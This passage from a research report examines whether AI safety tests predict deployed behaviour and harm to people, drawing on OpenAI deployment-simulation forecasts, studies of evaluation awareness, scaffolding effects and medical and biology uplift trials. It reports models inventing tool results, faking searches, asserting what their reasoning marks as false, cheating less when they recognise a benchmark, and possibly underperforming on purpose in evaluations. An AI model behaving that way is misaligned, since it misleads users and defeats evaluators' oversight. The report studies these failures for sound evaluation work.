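independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, twelve releases are worth fewer than four, and a hundred are worth fewer than five. Pooling releases from several developers helps only as far as their methods differ.

Training methods shared by past releases are less of a problem if the next model uses them too. The fitted line already includes any direct effect common to all those releases, so its prediction for another similar model may be quite good. The problem arises when the developer changes how it trains models, because even a hundred releases made with the old method cover only one class of treatment. Chou and colleagues list the model version among the circumstances that can affect whether a past result carries over.

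A developer could add to its record of past experiments by including tests of smaller changes, such as new filters or revised instructions, which are far more frequent than new models. These tests would help it judge the next filter, but a new model may affect people in ways that no filter does. The developer could also split one large experiment by country and treat each country as a separate trial. This would show whether the link between proxy and harm varies between populations, but not how it varies between models, because every trial would compare the same two models.

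Pairs of results that link test behaviour to deployed behaviour are much easier to collect, because graders can score both and nobody has to follow up users. OpenAI has published such pairs for several of its models.

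## Does behaviour in tests match behaviour in deployment?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how one update changed ChatGPT's behaviour both in a test and in production, meaning real use. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Automated graders scored the new GPT-5 model and its predecessor on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, including self-harm, which was the test described earlier. OpenAI also estimated how much undesired answers decreased in production.

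| Area | Undesired answers in the test | Fall in the test | Fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test results matched the direction of change in production in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. That is unsurprising, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance. For self-harm, the improvement was slightly larger in production than in the test, but the 65% figure includes the effect of other safeguards the company was rolling out.

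Three pairs of results can't establish a trial-level association, and these are closer to one pair because a single update produced them all. Falls of 89% and 61% in the test were both accompanied by a fall of 65% in production, so the pairs don't show how much a larger fall in the test adds to the fall in production. They also can't show whether the test would have detected an update that made things worse, since OpenAI designed this one to help in all three areas. In a later account of its work on long-running agents, OpenAI said that improving results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, but gave no figures.

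### Difficult prompts across four releases

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), provides a longer record. It compares the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For nine kinds of disallowed content, it reports how often each model failed on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, and how often the same kind of content appeared in production.

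The results for self-harm are closest to the chatbot example:

| Model | Failures on difficult self-harm prompts | Unsafe self-harm answers in production, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures fell by 72% on the difficult prompts but by only 26% in production. The 26% figure is uncertain because it is based on few unsafe answers. The researchers sampled about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a rate of 5 per 100,000 corresponds to roughly ten unsafe answers.

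The nine categories and three changes of model give 27 such comparisons. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of those 13 (54%), about what would be expected by chance. Three of the six misses involved extremist content, where the models passed every difficult prompt before and after the change, so the test results could not predict which way the production rate would move.

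Scores on the difficult prompts also did not distinguish between categories. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, they got worse in all eight categories where they changed, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 they got better in all eight. In production, four of the eight categories got worse and four got better with the first model change, and three got worse and five got better with the second. The test scores may have mostly reflected how strict each model was overall.

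### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a different test, *deployment simulation*, which replaces difficult prompts with a sample of ordinary ones. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
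3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Fix the instructions for the automated graders, and use them to count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceptive conduct such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

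The researchers already knew what had happened in production with the three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so they made all the GPT-5.4 forecasts they report without knowing those results, though some came after the release.

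Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 comparisons (92%). Without the three extremism cases, simulation was right in nine out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven out of ten, a much smaller gap. Simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods predicted a fall but the production rate rose by two thirds.

Unlike a score on difficult prompts, a simulated rate is also a direct forecast of the production rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

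| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

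Simulation correctly predicted that misstatements about tools would triple. Its worst error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It also predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly less common, but they became two and a half times as common. Missing this change is worrying because growing reliance made safe-looking answers more dangerous in the chatbot examples.

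### How much better than reusing the old rate

A simple way to forecast a new model's behaviour is to assume that it will misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour better than this method, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in the other nine.

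The result depends partly on the scoring method. The registered score measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed counts, so it gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. Simulation would have had the better average score without one category, knowingly presenting untrue information, where it lost more than it gained in all the others combined.

Simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only three of the nine more stable categories, because the old rate is already a good estimate when behaviour changes little. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so it can't limit simulation to the categories where it works best.

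Across 60 forecasts in the paper, simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and the old rates contain the same information.

A company deciding whether to release an update needs to know how rates will change, and neither test predicts the size of changes well. Based on the published rates for disallowed content, the trial-level R² on a log scale is about 0.3 for simulation and 0.35 for the difficult prompts, excluding four comparisons with a test score of zero. Random variation in small counts lowers both figures. Simulation is therefore better at predicting the direction of changes and the actual rates, but it has not been shown to be better at predicting which changes will be largest. The direct comparison of rate forecasts for GPT-5.4 favoured simulation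 over the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat that as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

A simulated conversation can differ from a real one because users have started sending different messages by the time the new model is released, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product.

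Williams and colleagues separated these errors after the release by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. Any remaining gap between the simulated and production rates had to come from how they ran the model, and this was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference between their software and the production system, and they have since fixed it.

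The researchers also ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The simulation's predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, it correctly predicted which one would misbehave more often. This accuracy is modest, but better than one might expect from such old messages, and outside researchers can obtain it without OpenAI's private data.

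Rates of misbehaviour in deployment also change over time, so a forecast that is accurate in March may be wrong by May. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the model's standing instructions rather than from users.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with its coding agent, Codex. When a further model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, nearly the 50%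 expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator extra information, such as a copy of the original code and the original responses. The safety document for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in September 2026, includes a forecast of this kind for internal Codex use.

### What a simulated rate can supply

Deployment simulation estimates P*(z | do(x)), the part of the transport formula that must come from the target population. The tester gives every model the same conversations, so differences in subscribers' habits can't be mistaken for an effect of the update, as they can in usage logs.

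The simulation provides no information about the other part, the link between the proxy and harm. It ends when the model has written its reply, and the user never receives that reply, so it causes no harm that could be measured.

A typical error in the forecast rate can also matter a great deal. In the chatbot example, the current model gives unsafe answers in 2% of deployed conversations, which leads to 198 cases of harm per 100,000. Suppose a simulation forecasts 1.5% for the updated model, and the forecast is off by the median factor of 1.5. The true rate is then either 1% or 2.25%, which leads to 149 or 210 cases, so the company wouldn't know whether the update helps. Simulating both models and comparing the results can reduce this problem, because errors that affect both equally cancel out.

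One of the method's three further limits is that it can miss rare behaviours. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

The new model writes only the final reply, and the earlier ones come from the old model. The simulation can therefore also miss harm that builds up gradually, as when a flattering model leads someone further into a delusion with every exchange. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. But the graders in the main study judged only the final reply, and the harm from a long conversation may not be visible in any single reply.

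The same graders score both the simulated and the real conversations. If they miss politely worded bad advice, both rates will be too low by the same amount and the forecast will look accurate. Agreement between the two rates therefore shows only that the simulation reproduces the behaviour the graders can detect. To detect deception, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would be much less useful if signs of deceptive intent stopped appearing in that reasoning.

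### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

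A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but the usual worry is that it will behave better, which would make it look safer than it is. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported experiments in which removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in production. The two OpenAI researchers studied how agents responded when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. They compared the agents' decisions in the tests with production decisions that involved a comparable distinction.

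Models' beliefs about the test's objective may explain this gap, which was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one shifted their success rate substantially in opposite directions.

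The experiment is good evidence that the supposed objective affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the objective explains the whole gap. Hsu and Arnesen changed the objective only in tests, and the production decisions may have been easier in ways that their matching missed.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar distinction in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Its reasoning sometimes treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. It complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A tester who only counts how often a model mentions being tested would combine two groups of answers with very different compliance rates.

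### What this does to the test result

Testers often assume that a test differs from deployment only in its mix of inputs, and that they can correct for this by reweighting the test results. The correction works only if the model responds to the same kind of input in the same way in both settings.

Hsu and Arnesen's findings make that assumption doubtful. The clues that reveal a test are also inputs, but a tester who records only each question's topic and difficulty can't correct for them. In a selection diagram, S now points to the objective that the model infers, which affects the proxy. Without a record of that objective, the tester can't predict the rate of unsafe behaviour in deployment from topic and difficulty alone.

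An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison between two models. An agent comes across a warning while working on a task. How often it respects the warning depends on what it treats the situation as:

| Situation inferred by the agent | Respects the warning | Old model, in the test | New model, in the test | Either model, in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 90% | 40% of cases | 40% | 95% |
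| A test of whether it can finish the task | 50% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| A test of whether it respects warnings | 98% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| **Warnings respected overall** | | **71%** | **90%** | **88%** |

Hsu and Arnesen found that the old model does worse in the test than in deployment. The new model is better at inferring the test's purpose, so its score rises by 19 points, but its behaviour in deployment doesn't change.

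A test that overstates how often models fail can still give a developer an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, provided that it keeps erring in that direction. It isn't a safe way to compare models, though, because the size of the error can change from one model to the next.

The gap may also be changing as models improve. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

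That experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line told the models what the benchmark measures as well as that it was a benchmark. But it shows that two successive models can react very differently to the same clue. A tester comparing them would have found that the newer model cheated about 87% less often than the older one with the line included, but 40% less often without it.

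Developers rarely publish the figures needed to correct test results for a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's reviewers inspect a model's internal activity as well as its words, and the company reported that in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell in which direction to adjust the audit's results.

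*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including making tests more like deployment, keeping information about tests out of training data and directly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. If that awareness comes in several kinds, suppressing only one could move test results further from deployed behaviour. Using realistic conversations avoids this problem and is easier to check, because a developer can compare how often the model treats simulated and real conversations as tests.

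### The software around the model

A model that doesn't recognise a test can still behave differently in deployment if the test leaves out something important. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "eval-deployment mismatch" and treats it as a separate problem. Most safety benchmarks, for instance, send a question directly to a model and grade the reply. Many products instead put the model inside a *scaffold*, software that breaks up tasks, calls the model repeatedly and passes the results along.

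Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much this matters, using six leading models from February 2026. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusing harmless requests. Gringras gave each model the questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations:

- **ReAct**, in which the model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points.
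- **A multi-agent scaffold**, in which several instances of the model contribute to an answer, also lowered it by 0.8 points.
- **Map-reduce**, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate instances and combines the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within two points as equivalent. By that standard, only map-reduce made a difference for the average model, causing about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

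The cause seems to have been the format of the questions. When the map-reduce scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had visible option markers before the split, but afterwards at most five inputs at any worker position still had them. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the last step had to turn their replies into a choice.

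To examine format separately, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used for comparison, fell by 9.2 points. When the format stayed fixed, a scaffold that gave each worker the whole question hardly changed the results.

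These gaps don't show that a model is more sycophantic when it sees answer options, because the scoring method changed too. A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice replies, while a language model judged the open ones. The gaps still matter to developers, because users rarely give a chatbot four options, and a multiple-choice score can be many points away from the score the same questions would produce in open conversation. Using a keyword search instead of the language-model judge to recognise refusals would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

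The study compares one kind of test with another and includes no real deployments, so it shows that measured behaviour depends on the set-up but not which set-up is closest to actual use. Gringras also built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although the map-reduce result held when he excluded that model.

The effects also varied widely between models, though the averages were small. On the sycophancy benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These effects differ by 35.6 points, which is nearly the 38-point range across all six models when Gringras asked the questions directly (11% to 49%).

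A company that chose the less sycophantic of two models in a direct test could thus end up with the more sycophantic product. Neither an average over many models nor a combined safety score can rule this out. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to very good. He concludes that developers have to test each model in the configuration they intend to deploy.

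## Does a model's behaviour predict harm to people?

Even an accurate count of unsafe answers in deployment does not show how many people they hurt. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led study, evaluated 888 replies from four public chatbots to 222 medical questions. It classed 5% of Claude's replies as unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3. The paper suggests that millions of patients could be getting unsafe advice. But the study followed no patients, so it can't show how often someone would have acted on an unsafe reply or whether they would have been harmed.

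Whether a model's reply does harm depends on the user, who may misread it, ignore it or never ask the right question. Two randomised trials published in February 2026 included human users. One tested whether chatbots help the public with medical decisions, and the other tested whether they help novices with laboratory biology.

### Chatbots as medical assistants

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

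The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant completed up to two scenarios between August and October 2024, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
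|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they were using. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. They chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. The 301 people in the control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

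Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest occurred because many participants left a relevant condition out of their answer even after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

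A grader who reads real conversations can detect that a model missed a diagnosis because the user left out a symptom. But the grader would give full marks to a reply that named the right condition, even if the user then disregarded it. Counting good and bad replies in production, as OpenAI does, therefore can't reveal failures that occur when users disregard a correct reply.

The models' ranking also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone and most often in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The gaps between the models tested alone are too large to be due to chance. But the margins of error overlap for the conversations and for the users' answers, so the change in ranking is less certain.

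Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the human results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

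The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the best action in 57.3%. They were also far more uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. When the simulated patients' rate of choosing the best action was ten percentage points higher, the real people's rate was only about two or three points higher. The two groups' rates of naming a relevant condition were unrelated. Calibration, which Persson and colleagues used to improve predictions about headlines, could correct a constant overestimate, but it can't do much with a simulated score that is unrelated to the real one.

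The trial did not measure harm itself. None of the participants were ill, and a frightened patient might read a reply more or less carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. All wrong choices also count equally in the score, although staying at home with bleeding in the brain is far worse than calling an ambulance for a migraine. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher test scores will lead to better results for users.

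### Novices in a biology laboratory

A medical chatbot can do harm by failing to help, whereas in biology the fear is that a model will enable an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. *Human uplift studies* measure how much a model helps by comparing what people can do with and without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help novices with biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally screen for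 dangerous requests turned off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

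The models seemed to help people make progress. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Someone with more time than the study's eight weeks might turn that progress into success.

The same generation of models had done extremely well on knowledge tests. According to the AI evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks when they had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The pooled estimate from the laboratory is about a third of that. The two ratios come from different tasks and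 people, but the gap is large enough that the computer-based result would be a poor forecast of the laboratory one.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement, and then test whether they can exclude it. Both intervals in the table have an upper limit of 2.62, so a fivefold effect is unlikely for these models and these novices.

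### Why the models didn't help more

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the questions for knowledge tests in technical language, while novices don't know what to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

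Bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined one of the tasks using participants' notebooks and conversations. The task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting this step right. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill.

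According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable plan, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The people who planned well may have been more able, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than this figure implies. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle badly written questions better.

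What held people back in the trial affects whether its result applies to a newer model. Better advice would change little if the obstacle was manual skill. But if wrong advice held them back, a newer model could raise the success rate considerably, even if it scored only a few points higher on a knowledge test where its predecessor was already near the maximum. The link between test scores and human performance would then differ between the two models, violating the surrogacy condition.

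Trials with stronger models have so far been small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten people used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The result was not statistically significant. The trial had no group working without a model, so it could show only whether Beam added to the risk that Kimi K3 already posed. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

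Even a precise estimate of uplift wouldn't show how likely a novice's success in a laboratory is to lead to an attack on the public, and estimates of that likelihood come from judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked biology experts and people with strong forecasting records what a future trial would imply. They predicted that a finding of fivefold uplift would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, but nobody has outcome data to check that figure. They evidently didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift, which makes sense if novices with chatbots are only one of several possible sources of such an outbreak.

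### From scores to estimates of risk

Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve harm. The warning applies to most of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, because 79% rely mainly or only on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction.

Yu and colleagues propose several ways to bring scores closer to risk. The simplest is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

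estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their reported rates, because their printed figures for violence and sexual content do not match its results.

| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Accepted, per 100,000 requests |
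|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model accepted violent requests about nine times as often as requests about self-harm, but the estimated frequencies in the last column differ by a factor of about 800. A company could use such figures to see which failures users are likely to encounter most often. But the formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts. It also treats every accepted request as equally harmful, although one reply about self-harm could do more harm than hundreds of replies with sexual content.

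A second proposal therefore adds severity. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios involving American teenagers' mental health and had experts convert four levels of severity into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They then multiplied the weighted results by estimates of how many teenagers use each product. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the estimated burden of Claude Sonnet 5, although both fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the estimated share of users, which was 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. Dividing each total by the number of conversations gives a burden per conversation of about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. A parent choosing a chatbot would want these figures per conversation, though the totals might be more useful to a regulator deciding where to look first.

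Yu and colleagues say that this burden doesn't estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed. The calculation uses experts' severity weights in place of a link between poor replies and injuries. The result is useful for setting priorities, but it can't show that an update reduced injuries by any particular amount.

They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. The margin is sensible, but the failure rate is not always a lower bound. Developers often choose difficult prompts for testing, and OpenAI's models failed far more often on such prompts than in production.

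### The case for testing capabilities

Trials with people are proxies too. The laboratory participants did not want to hurt anyone, and they worked on separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment and join the steps together, but could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks or recruit someone with experience. METR adds that trials may understate what models make possible, because participants are slow to learn how to use the models and outsiders may take months to build helpful tools around a new one.

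Trial results also go out of date quickly. By the time they are published, few people may still be using the configuration that was tested. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and participants gained access to two new ones partway through. According to METR, the project cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version during a study and treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

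A capability test is quick, and a low score can be strong evidence that a risk is low. If a model could help someone make a weapon only by supplying certain knowledge, and the test shows that it lacks that knowledge, the risk from that kind of help is low, whatever users do with its replies. This assumes only that an incapable model's advice almost never leads to success, so the tester doesn't need to know how often a capable model's advice does. METR says that companies could use biology tests in this way until recently, because models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, and a high score doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is high, as the laboratory trial showed.

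The argument from a low score also depends on the test covering the knowledge an attacker would need and on the model performing as well as it can. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation. The developer also has to consider whether someone could add the missing capability later, through further training or better tools. The argument works only for harms that require a capable model. It doesn't apply to bad medical advice, for example, because a chatbot that knows little medicine is more dangerous to its users.

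To address the problem of speed, METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to validate the tests that companies run on every model in between. This would work only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not suit a model whose release nobody can reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting an equation that predicts uplift from scores on several benchmarks, and running a new trial whenever the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This would apply trial-level association to capabilities, but there are again few trials to learn from. Benchmarks on which every new model scores near the maximum would also add almost nothing to the prediction.

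Uplift studies of dangerous skills have to use safer tasks as stand-ins. Researchers cannot ethically check these against the dangerous task itself, but Vaccaro and colleagues want them to check that performance on the stand-ins predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of strong predictive performance. That is a low threshold for a safety decision, since a task that barely met it would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

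### Who records the harm

In some fields, institutions already record the outcome, as universities do with grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues used grades to measure the effect of an AI tutor in a randomised trial of 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support (p < 0.10). Students with access also used their courses' online learning systems much less. Checking the tutor's explanations for errors would not have revealed the lower grades, because students can do worse when they replace other study with a tutor, even if its answers are all correct.

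Evidence accumulates quickly when outcome data are this easy to obtain. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 studies of cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March.

For most harms that safety tests are meant to prevent, a record of some kind exists, but it lacks something essential:

| Harm | Who records it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Courts, and databases of takedown notices | Infringements that nobody pursues |
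| Self-harm | Hospitals, coroners and health surveys | Any earlier conversation with a chatbot |
| Injury after bad medical advice | Clinics and hospitals | The advice, and people who never sought care |
| A deliberate outbreak | Public health authorities | Enough cases to estimate a rate |

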